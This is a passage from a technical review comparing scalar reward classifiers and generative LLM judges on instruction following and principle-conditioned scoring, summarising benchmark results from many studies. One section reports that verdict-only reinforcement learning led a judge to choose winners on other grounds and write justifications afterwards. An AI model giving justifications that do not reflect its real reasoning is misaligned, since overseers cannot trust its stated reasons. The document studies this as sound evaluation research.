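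The practical differences were small, though. Without a checklist, GPT-5 mini's picks met 85.7% of the constraints, Gemini 3 Flash's 85.4%, GLM-4.6's 83.7% and the Skywork classifier's 81.7%. Even the picks of Llama-3.1-8B, whose *IF-RewardBench* ranking was no better than chance, met 79.6%. There were two clear pairs of prompted judge and classifier, and the classifier did better in only one. Skywork's classifier beat prompted Llama-3.1-8B by about two points, but prompted Llama-3.3-70B beat the classifier from Malik and colleagues by 80.9% to 80.4%.

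### Same base model, same preference data

DeepSeek's paper comes closest to a controlled comparison on instruction following. Liu and colleagues trained several reward models from Gemma-2-27B, using the same preference data as far as each format allowed. Their main model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles and a critique, then rates each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Type of reward model | IFEval pairs | Chat Hard |
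|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry classifier | 66.0 | 86.2 |
| Classifier that reads both answers together | 62.9 | 86.8 |
| Written critique, then a number from a scoring layer | 62.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| Judge trained to name the better answer | 56.8 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 61.0 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes filtered by a classifier | 70.4 | 85.7 |

(The table omits one Chat Hard score because the paper prints identical results for two different models, apparently by mistake.)

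With one judgment each, the plain classifier beat DeepSeek-GRM by 6.2 points on the IFEval pairs and by 7.9 on Chat Hard. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, but the judge had more training data. Besides the preference data both models used, DeepSeek-GRM learned from more than a million general instructions and sample critiques. On RewardBench's safety section, however, DeepSeek-GRM led by 88.0 to 75.7. The DeepSeek-GRM paper suggests that classifiers pick up hidden features of the text, whereas a judge needs strong reasoning ability to examine an answer thoroughly. It also suggests giving judges tools for calculation and pattern matching, which language models do unreliably on their own.

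The last two rows help locate the problem. Summing 32 ratings gives a much finer scale and breaks most ties, but it raised the IFEval score by only 1.2 points, so coarse ratings can't have been the main weakness. The large gain came when a separate classifier removed the half of the 32 critiques it rated least reliable. The samples evidently included good critiques, but the judge's ratings didn't distinguish them from bad ones.

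*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained every type of reward model from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data. The classifier reached an average τ_b of 0.673, compared with 0.588 for a judge that writes its analysis and scores as text. When a classifier read the written analysis and produced the score itself, the combination reached 0.706 with the two parts trained towards separate goals, and 0.712 when training rewarded analyses that made the classifier's ranking more accurate. The analysis therefore contained useful information, and much of the judge's deficit came from turning it into a score.

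Those tests cover chat, mathematics, science, code and safety rather than stated constraints. Their prompts also come from the same collections as the training data, which may favor the classifier. *GRAM* (2025) found that classifiers did better than generative models on data like their training data but worse on unfamiliar data. *RRC* (2026) reports that a generative model ranked answers clearly better than a classifier when both were trained from Llama-3.2-3B on the same preferences, though most of that lead disappeared when the models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek comparison is more relevant to instruction following than any of these, but it covers only one base model and one way of training a judge.

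### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Training a judge only on whether its final verdict is correct can make its reasoning worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, started with a judge that lists criteria, compares two answers on each and then names a winner. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone raised its verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. This suggests that the judge was partly choosing a winner on other grounds and writing a justification afterwards.

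To counter this, the team trained a separate model to compare the answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model. This, together with guidance on which criteria to use, raised accuracy to 65.8% on individual criteria and 76.7% on verdicts. A judge of instruction following needs to be accurate on individual criteria because each constraint has its own right answer.

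*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by having the judge first list the differences between two answers and separate those that matter from superficial ones, such as length. Its judge, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 82.6 on Chat Hard. Other judges built on the same model, all of which write some kind of analysis, scored from 60.5 to 84.8. Since they share the same model size and generative format, the spread comes from how the developers trained them. In the comparison by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, a classifier, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, still had the highest Chat Hard score, at 91.4.

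Training as a judge can also damage a model's ability to follow instructions. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested several judges as ordinary assistants on IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.2, while RISE-Judge, a dedicated 7B judge from the same series, scored 44.2. The team's own 7B judge, whose training data include general instructions, scored 74.5. A model that has become worse at obeying constraints might also be worse at noticing when other models' responses break them. That could help explain the low scores of RRM-32B and RM-R1 on *IF-RewardBench*, but the team didn't test either model on IFEval.

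### Training to reason compared with a larger model

Judge training works much better in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study that used reinforcement learning to teach two Llama models to reason about pairs of answers. Besides the IFEval pairs, the team tested the models on FollowBenchEval, which has 205 pairs with constraints such as a word limit and a required word. On FollowBenchEval, a judge had to pick the right answer in both orders of the pair, so guessing would score 25%.

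| Model | FollowBenchEval | IFEval pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 30.2 | 52.8 |
| The same model after J1 training | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 52.2 | 62.3 |
| The same model after J1 training | 69.3 | 67.3 |

J1 training added 17 to 18 points on FollowBenchEval at both sizes, but it taught the judges more than reasoning. In most training pairs, the rejected answer responded to an altered version of the instruction, so the judges practised spotting the kind of mistake that LLMBar tests. The training also rewarded them for giving the correct verdict in both answer orders, which FollowBenchEval requires. General training in reasoning helped less. A Llama-3.3-70B trained on 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, with no specific training as a judge, scored 54.6, which is 2.4 points above the original.

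On both tests, moving from the 8B to the 70B model improved scores more than J1 training did. The 70B model without judge training beat the trained 8B judge by 3.9 points on FollowBenchEval and 8.3 on the IFEval pairs. On the IFEval pairs, the trained 8B judge also scored lower than ArmoRM, a classifier of the same size that scored 58.0. The trained 70B judge led DeepSeek's 27B classifier by only 1.3 points.

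The benefit of reasoning may also depend on model size. *Think Twice* (2025) compared published reward models on three general benchmarks and found that the RM-R1 judges outperformed both classifiers and non-reasoning judges only above 14 billion parameters. JudgeLRM-7B, a small reasoning judge, averaged 64.3, below even the weaker classifiers.

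## Whether a scalar model can follow a supplied principle

Classifiers may apply a stated principle poorly because they return a single number without reasoning step by step, or because they usually never see the principle. Leaderboard results can't separate these causes, since most judges read the criterion and write out their reasoning, while most classifiers do neither. Even on *IF-RewardBench*, only the judges received the checklist. Finding out which cause matters more requires a model that reads the principle but still returns only a number, and several teams have built such models since 2024.

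### Turning written comments into principles

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA call their method Binary Flexible Feedback. It starts from a public collection of 40,821 cases, each with a prompt, two answers and up to three comments from human annotators on each answer. The comments give reasons that an ordinary preference pair omits, such as that an answer's code lacks inline comments. The team had DeepSeek-V3 list the principles behind every comment, quote the passage it relied on, and mark whether the answer fulfilled each principle. The complaint about the code becomes "includes inline comments: no".

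The team then dropped principles that an answer fulfilled only partly, quotations that didn't match the comment, and "helpfulness", which describes an answer as a whole. The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised something similar. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million extracted principles remained, or 33,000 if equivalent remarks by different annotators are counted once. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extractions, and the majority agreed with 88.9%.

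The final data contain 1,414 different principles, more than half of them single words. The most common are clarity, accuracy and relevance. A model trained on these data therefore learns mainly to judge responses on broad qualities, and much less to check constraints such as "answer without the letter u".

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to reply Yes or No when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The model's score is the Yes/No score described at the start of this reference.

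### A classifier or a judge?

This model keeps the ordinary output layer of a language model, which makes it a generative judge by definition, but its arithmetic is that of a classifier. A language model computes the probability of a token from the dot product of the hidden representation h and that token's vector w, divided by a total over all tokens. In the difference between two log-probabilities, the total cancels:

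log p("Yes") − log p("No") = ⟨w_Yes − w_No, h⟩

This score uses the classifier's formula r = ⟨u, h⟩, where u is the difference between two rows of the output layer. The model scores each answer separately and writes no intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues list it as a scalar reward model, and Razin and colleagues' results on Yes/No judges support that grouping.

The model still differs from an ordinary classifier in two ways. It computes h from text that includes the principle, so the same answer can get different scores under different principles. It also learns from single answers labelled Yes or No, rather than from comparisons between two answers as a Bradley-Terry classifier does.

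The rank of a judge that writes verdicts can depend on whether the tester uses those verdicts or treats the judge as a classifier and reads a score from inside the model. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) ranked 50 judges both ways. On average, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.55, where 1 means an identical order, and on the adversarial LLMBar pairs it was 0.20. The top judge differed between the two rankings on seven of the eight benchmarks.

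### PrincipleBench

To test their model, Wang and colleagues obtained unpublished labels from an earlier NVIDIA dataset, whose annotators had marked answers for faults such as repetition or missing information. They reworded these into seven principles, which require an answer to be clear, be accurate, be relevant, avoid repetition, use the right language, include essential information, and meet the prompt's requirements. Three annotators agreed on the labels for each of the 487 pairs, which cover general chat, science, code and 13 natural languages.

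The team also trained a reasoning judge on the same principles as the scalar model, starting from Qwen3-32B. It analyses the answer before replying Yes or No. The comparison includes two outside judges designed to accept a user's criteria, R3 and the judge from *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The table gives accuracy in percent, overall and for two of the seven principles.

| Model | Type | Overall | Prompt's requirements | Right language |
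|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle-conditioned model | Scalar (Yes/No) | 91.6 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar classifier | 89.7 | 92.0 | 66.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, similar data | Scalar classifier | 89.5 | 90.7 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar classifier | 87.5 | 90.7 | 66.7 |
| Principle-conditioned reasoning judge | Dedicated judge | 83.8 | 84.0 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | Dedicated judge | 82.1 | 82.7 | 62.5 |
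| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Dedicated judge | 73.9 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| RewardAnything-8B | Dedicated judge | 73.5 | 75.3 | 87.5 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | Dedicated judge | 67.2 | 65.3 | 41.7 |

A scalar model scores higher than any reasoning judge, but that may not be because it follows principles better. The Bradley-Terry classifier, which learned from the same prompts and answers but never saw a principle, scores only 2.1 points lower. The difference is ten pairs (446 against 436) and could easily be luck. Almost nine in ten of the pairs can evidently be solved without reading the principle, probably because an answer with a fault that three people noticed tends to be worse overall.

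The category scores show where the net gain of ten pairs came from. They convert to whole numbers of pairs if the categories contain between 24 and 150 pairs each, 487 in total. If those sizes are right, the principle-conditioned model gained four pairs on repetition, three each on relevance and essential information, two on clarity and one on language. It lost two on accuracy and one on the prompt's requirements. That last category is the largest and the closest to instruction following. A gain there would have been surprising, since both models already receive the requirements in the prompt.

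Differences in size and scoring complicate the comparison with the judges. All the scalar models have about 70 billion parameters, while the judges have between 8 and 49 billion. NVIDIA's reasoning judge starts from a Qwen model less than half the size of the Llama model behind the scalar model it is compared with, so the judge's 7.8-point deficit may come from the base model. The judges that compare answers in pairs also had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders, which the scalar models did not have to do.

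The language column is the exception to the general order. NVIDIA's reasoning judge got all 24 pairs right, while the scalar models got between 16 and 21, though 24 pairs is a small sample. One would expect written reasoning to help here, because the task splits naturally into identifying the user's language and then the answer's.

Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning judges do worse elsewhere because they start from models trained on mathematics and code, and so give too much weight to correctness. They point out that their judge beats their scalar model on RM-Bench (86.2 to 83.6) and JudgeBench (81.4 to 76.3), where correctness mostly determines which response is better. But a judge that overweights correctness should also do well on the accuracy column of PrincipleBench, and theirs scored 84.0 there, compared with 89.4 for the scalar model. A weaker base model would explain both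 that result and the judge's low scores on relevance and clarity.

### Changing the principle at test time

If a model uses the principle, replacing it with a less suitable one should lower the model's benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They normally gave the model a principle chosen for each part of the benchmark, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics, but in one variation they used "accuracy of information" throughout. They also trained a separate model on only one principle, "helpfulness".

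| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry classifier | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on one principle | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with one | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with a chosen one | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The text of the principle affects the score. On RM-Bench, each step from the classifier to the full model added between 1.4 and 2 points. On JudgeBench, training on many principles added nothing by itself, but choosing the principle for each part added 5.4 points.

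It is less clear that the model responds to the principle's meaning. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems, the chosen principle was "ethical compliance", which seems to have little to do with them. The model scored 74.5 with that principle and 69.4 with "accuracy of information". If it applied principles as a person would, it should have scored higher with accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore come from wordings that happen to suit the benchmark.

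Conditioning on a principle helps most clearly on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The principle-conditioned model scored 80.5 there, against 64.2 for the Bradley-Terry classifier. On the easy part, where style favours the right answer, the classifier scored higher, at 89.2 to 85.5. A model less influenced by style would be expected to show this pattern.

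The benefit may depend on a large base model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the principle-conditioned model beat the Bradley-Terry classifier by only 1.1 points on each benchmark. The results also depended on how strict the consensus filter was. Loosening it almost tripled the training data to 95,000 cases but lowered the JudgeBench score from 76.3 to 72.3. Tightening it cut the data to 11,000 cases and lowered the score to 73.7.

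The team didn't vary the principle on PrincipleBench. Giving the model a wrong principle would have shown how many of its 446 correct choices depended on reading the correct principle.

### RABench

Yu and colleagues built RABench to test whether reward models can apply unseen principles. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, kept 50 for the benchmark and used the rest to train their own judge. The prompts come from RewardBench, and ten language models answered them with instructions to follow a given principle.

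Some principles differ greatly from ordinary ideas of a good answer. One principle asks for gentle teasing, and one of the prompts used with it asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. In the paper's example, RewardAnything-8B scores a plain, serious refusal 1 out of 5 and a playful reply that still discourages theft 5 out of 5. A classifier trained on typical safety data might well rank the two replies the other way round.

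To produce the labels, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored and ranked the answers to every prompt. An algorithm then searched for the longest sequence of answers whose order enough models agreed on, for example three of the four. It put the remaining answers at the bottom, so an answer the models disagreed about could end up last regardless of its quality. Two people checked every ranking, and the benchmark includes only the 1,002 that both accepted, which are equivalent to 31,806 preference pairs.

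| Model | Family | Pairwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything-8B | Dedicated judge | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted judge | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 72.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Scalar classifier | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 71.3 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Scalar classifier | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Prompted judge | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar classifier | 63.0 |

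Of the top three models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 helped make the labels, and RewardAnything-8B was trained on labels made in the same way. Their lead therefore partly measures agreement with the labelling models. Human checking reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the checkers could only accept or reject rankings the models proposed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped make the labels, yet it scored ten points lower than GPT-4.1. Other models with a Kendall's τ close to Gemini's 0.601 have an accuracy of about 80%. Gemini's accuracy is lower, possibly because some of its outputs were unusable and counted as wrong in accuracy but not in τ. Its true rank may therefore be higher.

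Below the top three, the families' scores overlap. The FsfairX classifier matched Qwen3-8B as a prompted judge and beat GPT-4.1 Nano by seven points, although it was not trained to apply a separate principle. RABench is harder than PrincipleBench to solve without seeing the principle, but judging general quality still helps a lot. All ten models produced answers intended to follow the principle, so the stronger models' answers tended to be better by any standard.

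Tests on variants of RewardAnything-8B are the most useful for separating the two handicaps. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, the model's accuracy fell 14.5 points, from 81.9% to 67.4%. When they kept the principles but stopped the model from reasoning before its verdict, accuracy fell 8 points, to 73.9%. The second drop may be an overestimate of the value of reasoning, because the model had learned to judge with it. A model trained to answer directly might have lost less.

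The wording of the principle also matters. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, RewardAnything-8B scored 82.5 under a principle that counted only accuracy and 81.6 when length could break ties. It scored notably lower when the principle weighted length and accuracy equally. Listing two goals could produce worse results than the vague principle "Good responses are preferred", because the list did not specify which goal took priority.

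### Tests that reverse the preference

A benchmark can check that a model uses the supplied criterion by including every pair of answers twice, under two criteria that favour different answers. A model that ignores the criterion ranks the pair the same way both times, so it scores 50%.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first large collection of this kind, Reasonable Preference Reversal. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts, answers and criteria. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and history, the second covers sales and supply chains, and each of the two criteria requires the subject matter of one answer. A second version of the collection replaces each criterion with a scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class, and the model has to infer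 from it what matters. People agreed with the labels for 97% of the sampled criteria and 95% of the sampled scenarios.

The team also trained a scalar model on such cases, starting from an existing 7B classifier based on Mistral. This model came more than a year before the one that Wang and colleagues describe as the first scalar reward model to accept a user's principles. The last column of the table shows results on Multifaceted Bench, a separate test where the criterion is a system prompt. All figures are accuracies in percent.

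| Model | Family | No criterion | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained with criteria | Scalar classifier | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted judge | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| UltraRM-13B | Scalar classifier | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B, original | Scalar classifier | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
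| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 49.4 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Dedicated judge | 50.3 | 79.9 | 67.5 | 64.4 |

Without the criterion in the prompt, every model scored at chance. With it, the original Mistral classifier scored 86.7, slightly more than the prompted 8B judge, even though its training had not prepared it for such cases. The classifier normally fails to follow criteria only because testers leave them out of the prompt. Training on reversals raised its score to 98.5. Some of that gain comes from training on data that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same way as the test data, but the trained classifier also led by ten points on Multifaceted Bench, which another team created.

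These criteria are easy to apply, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases to make the right choice clear. The same paper shows that the reversal matters. Given the criterion, the original Mistral classifier gained almost 36 points on the reversal test. On Preference Bench, an earlier test that supplies criteria but doesn't reverse them, it gained 2.1 points, from 89.4 to 91.5, which is the same as the gain on PrincipleBench.

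### Scoring answers together or apart

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a later reversal test based on 10,794 votes from LMArena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. The team used only requests where taste matters more than technical accuracy, such as creative writing. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o wrote criteria that would favour one and criteria that would favour the other. The team could then compare results when the criteria support the person's vote with results when they oppose it.

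Two kinds of scalar model were trained from Qwen3-4B. One scores each answer separately and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other reads both answers together and returns the probability that the second is better. The table gives accuracy in percent on topics absent from the training data.

| Model | Sees the criteria | Criteria support the vote | Criteria oppose the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
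| Trained scalar, both answers together | Yes | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted judge | Yes | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted judge | Yes | 95.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted judge | Yes | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| Trained scalar, answers separately | Yes | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| Trained scalar, both answers together | No | 64.6 | 35.4 |

A 4B model that returns only a number beat GPT-4.1 at following supplied criteria, most clearly when the criteria went against the popular choice. The prompted judges all did worse on those cases. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the judges having absorbed the average person's preferences, which interfere with the stated criteria. But the scalar model had an advantage because GPT-4o wrote the criteria for both training and testing while looking at both answers. A trained model could learn how GPT-4o describes a pair, and GPT-4.1 had no such training.

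Surprisingly, scoring the answers separately (fifth row) gave worse results than prompting the untrained Qwen3-4B. Both trained models take the criteria as input and return a number, so the worse results must have another cause. Jia and colleagues point to the nature of the criteria. Whether an answer is "detailed" depends on the alternatives, and a model that sees one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with.

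The Mistral classifier of Pitis and colleagues also scored answers separately and reached 98.5, so this limit can't apply to separate scoring in general. Its criteria mostly name subject matter that only one of the two answers contains, which a model can detect by reading one answer at a time. It also started from a classifier already trained to score answers, whereas the Qwen model had to learn scoring as well. Checkable constraints resemble the pineapple case more than the "detailed" one, since an answer either contains the letter u or doesn't. In DeepSeek's matched comparison on the IFEval pairs, the classifier that read both answers together did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

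A third attempt supports scoring responses separately when the training includes criteria. For *Omni-Reward*, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained a Bradley-Terry classifier from MiniCPM-o-2.6, a model that handles text, images, video and sound, and supplied the criterion as a system message. On text, the classifier chose correctly 75.3% of the time on a test that allowed ties as a third option. A version trained only on general preferences, without the 69,000 examples that state a criterion, scored 54.9%, which was worse than the 61.4% the base model scored when prompted as a judge without further training.

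The same team's reasoning judge scored 71.2%, four points below the classifier. It started from a different model and was trained on 3% as much data, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better. GPT-4o, used as a prompted judge, scored higher than both at 78.2%. The scoring of ties also slightly favoured the classifier, because the testers chose the tie margin that gave the classifier its highest accuracy.

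### When a judge ignores the criterion

Judges routinely receive the criterion, but they don't always use it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of each criterion in 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with written grading criteria, and left the answers unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2% of cases with Llama's.

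Those figures probably overstate the failure. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand only qualitatively. Some answers can also fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that doesn't mention doctors should fail both a criterion that requires advice to see one and a criterion that requires advice against it. Still, such cases would have to be very common to explain why more than two thirds of the verdicts stayed the same.

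Reversals also occur naturally when people rate one pair of answers on several qualities. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,425 such ratings for answers to 425 questions about images. For 315 of the questions, at least two criteria favour different answers, for example because one answer is more logical and the other makes up fewer details. The strongest judges were right on every criterion for only 32.8% of open-ended questions and 53.2% of reasoning questions. If errors are independent, this corresponds to roughly 72% and 83% accuracy on each criterion, since there are a little over three criteria per question.

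Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, which made the test harder for those three judges in particular. They tested no scalar classifiers, but one that ignored the criterion would score zero on their measure of resolved conflicts. Judges that other developers had fine-tuned on overall preferences became better at checking answers against the image, but not at judging by separate criteria.

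Pitis and colleagues ran the hardest version of this test on both scalar classifiers and generative judges by asking for bad examples and telling the models to rate poor answers higher. A model that follows this instruction should disagree with the usual preferences, so lower agreement is better. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, Llama-3-70B-Instruct agreed with the usual preference 35.2% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%. The UltraRM classifier agreed 71.9% of the time, down only slightly from 77.1% without the instruction, and the small judge Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 69.8% of the time. Even the Mistral classifier trained on reversals agreed 51.8% of the time. It had learned to apply criteria that describe a good answer, but on these pairs the large general models were better at applying one that asked for a bad answer.

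## How much training data and base models move the rankings

Omni-Reward's classifier gained 20 points on text when its training data included stated criteria, with no change to its design. Malik and colleagues measured such effects more broadly while building RewardBench 2, training 120 classifiers with the same architecture and Bradley-Terry loss but different base models, preference data and training settings. Any differences in how these models rank on instruction following can't come from the type of reward model, because all of them are scalar classifiers.

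### The 120 classifiers

Most runs started from Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, after only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. Other runs started from later versions of Tulu 3, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, or from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Five runs used 70B models. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were built from the same Llama base model, so they differ only in their post-training.

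The team trained on two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu mixture has 270,000 pairs from many sources, with GPT-4o deciding which answer is better. The Skywork mixture has 80,000 pairs that Skywork AI selected from existing collections. Training on both together gave the best overall average with every base model, and training on only part of either mixture lowered scores. As a control, the team also trained classifiers on the Tulu mixture with its labels reversed, and the worst of these scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below guessing.

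Each run trained for one, two or three epochs at one of three learning rates. For each combination of base model and training data, the table gives the scores of the best classifier across all settings and random seeds. Random guessing would score 25 on both subsets.

| Base model | Precise IF: Tulu data | Skywork data | Both | Focus: Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
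| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 71.3 | 93.7 | 88.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 33.1 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 72.3 | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 35.0 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 31.9 | 31.9 | 44.4 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Tulu 3 70B, SFT | 32.5 | – | 36.9 | 63.2 | – | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 41.9 | – | – | 86.5 |

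### Precise IF

The 18 classifiers' Precise IF scores range from 31.9 to 45.0, a spread of 13 points. In the paper's table of top models, the median judge and the median classifier are about one point apart, and the best judge leads the best classifier by about ten. Changing the training data or the base model can therefore move a classifier's score by as much as the gap between the two families. But none of the 18 classifiers came close to the two leading judges, which scored 54 and 55, so the choices of data and base model tested here don't explain those judges' lead.

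Neither mixture was consistently better for Precise IF. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Tulu mixture led by 7 points, but with the three small versions of Tulu 3, the Skywork mixture led by 2 to 6 points. With Qwen, each mixture alone gave a score of 31.9, and the two together gave 44.4.

Post-training had a more consistent effect. The team also used the combined data to train classifiers starting from the raw versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both scored 36.2, while the classifiers trained from the instruct versions both scored 44.4. Those trained from the three small Tulu models scored 38.8 to 40.0. A model that has already learned to follow instructions apparently becomes a somewhat better judge of whether other models' answers follow them.

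Larger base models did not improve the classifiers' scores at following criteria. The 70B Llama classifier scored 2.5 points lower than the 8B one trained on the same data, and the 70B Tulu classifiers scored 2 to 3 points lower than their 8B counterparts. The larger models still averaged higher across RewardBench 2 as a whole. The team did only five runs at 70B, so they had less chance to find good settings for those models.

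### How much the training settings matter

The table's "best" classifier seems to be the one with the highest average over all six subsets, which may not be the best on Precise IF. For example, the table's run with Qwen and the Tulu mixture lasted two epochs and scored 31.9 on Precise IF. A one-epoch run scored 38.1, though its average was slightly lower. Compared with the one-epoch run, adding the Skywork pairs gains 6.3 points rather than 12.5.

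Nine runs that trained Tulu 3 SFT on the Tulu mixture, differing only in epochs and learning rate, scored between 31.2 and 41.2 on Precise IF. So scores can vary by ten points even with the same data and base model, though some of that spread is probably chance, since Precise IF has only 160 items. (The paper's table of these runs has some column headings in the wrong order, but several rows match the main results, which identifies the Precise IF column.)

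With identical training settings (one epoch on the Tulu mixture at the middle learning rate), the classifier scored 45.0 when it started from Llama Instruct, 38.1 from Qwen and 37.5 from Tulu 3 SFT. Llama's lead of about seven points is therefore not caused by the selection, though it is based on very few runs.

A base model can also affect scores in a way unrelated to skill. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or a closely related one, slightly higher than other reward models did. This bias can't explain the differences on Precise IF, because all four answers to each item come from the same language model.

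### Focus

Preference data affected scores on Focus more than any other factor tested. The wrong answers in Focus respond to a slightly rewritten prompt, as in LLMBar. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.3 when trained on the Skywork mixture and 76.2 when trained on the Tulu mixture. The Skywork mixture scored higher with all five small base models, by 7 to 22 points. Adding the Tulu pairs to the Skywork mixture lowered the Focus score every time, even though it raised the overall average.

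Training settings can't explain the gap in Focus scores between the Tulu and Skywork data mixtures. Among the runs that started from Tulu 3 SFT, the nine trained on the Tulu mixture scored between 54.7 and 71.3, and the three trained on the Skywork mixture scored between 82.6 and 93.7.

The choice of training data alone can change which family looks better. When trained on the Skywork mixture, the Llama classifier narrowly beats all eight judges in the paper's table of top models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 92.1. It beats only four of them when trained on the Tulu mixture. But the Skywork version is less accurate on facts, scoring 62.5 on the Factuality subset compared with 75.4 for the Tulu version.

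The classifiers' lead in the public Focus ranking also depends on Skywork's data and models. Of the five off-the-shelf classifiers that beat every judge there, three are Skywork's own, and Liu and colleagues describe the other two, URM and QRM, as derivatives of the Skywork series.

### What is in the Skywork mixture

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they assembled the mixture from four main sources:

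- **Magpie** (59,539 pairs). Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers, about half of them on mathematics. The classifier ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest became the pair.
- **OffsetBias** (8,504 pairs). Strong language models wrote rejected answers that look well formed but contain specific errors.
- **HelpSteer2** (7,221 pairs). People rated the answers for helpfulness and other qualities.
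- **WildGuardMix** (6,709 pairs). Each pair contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer, and the prompts are deliberately misleading.

OffsetBias is the most likely cause of the high Focus scores. Its rejected answers are attractive but wrong, like those in Focus, so a classifier that simply rewards polish will rank many of these pairs wrongly, and training will correct it. Magpie is a less likely cause despite its size. Its labels come from ArmoRM, which scored only 76.6 on Focus, so a classifier that learned only ArmoRM's preferences would be unlikely to reach 92.3.

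Results on Chat Hard, which is drawn mostly from LLMBar, support this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 27B on three collections of pairs.

| Training data | Share from OffsetBias | Chat Hard: Llama 3.1 8B | Chat Hard: Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K, an earlier public mixture | none | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| Skywork's sources before filtering, 378,000 pairs | about 2% | 84.5 | 87.5 |
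| Skywork mixture, 80,000 pairs | about 10% | 87.3 | 91.4 |

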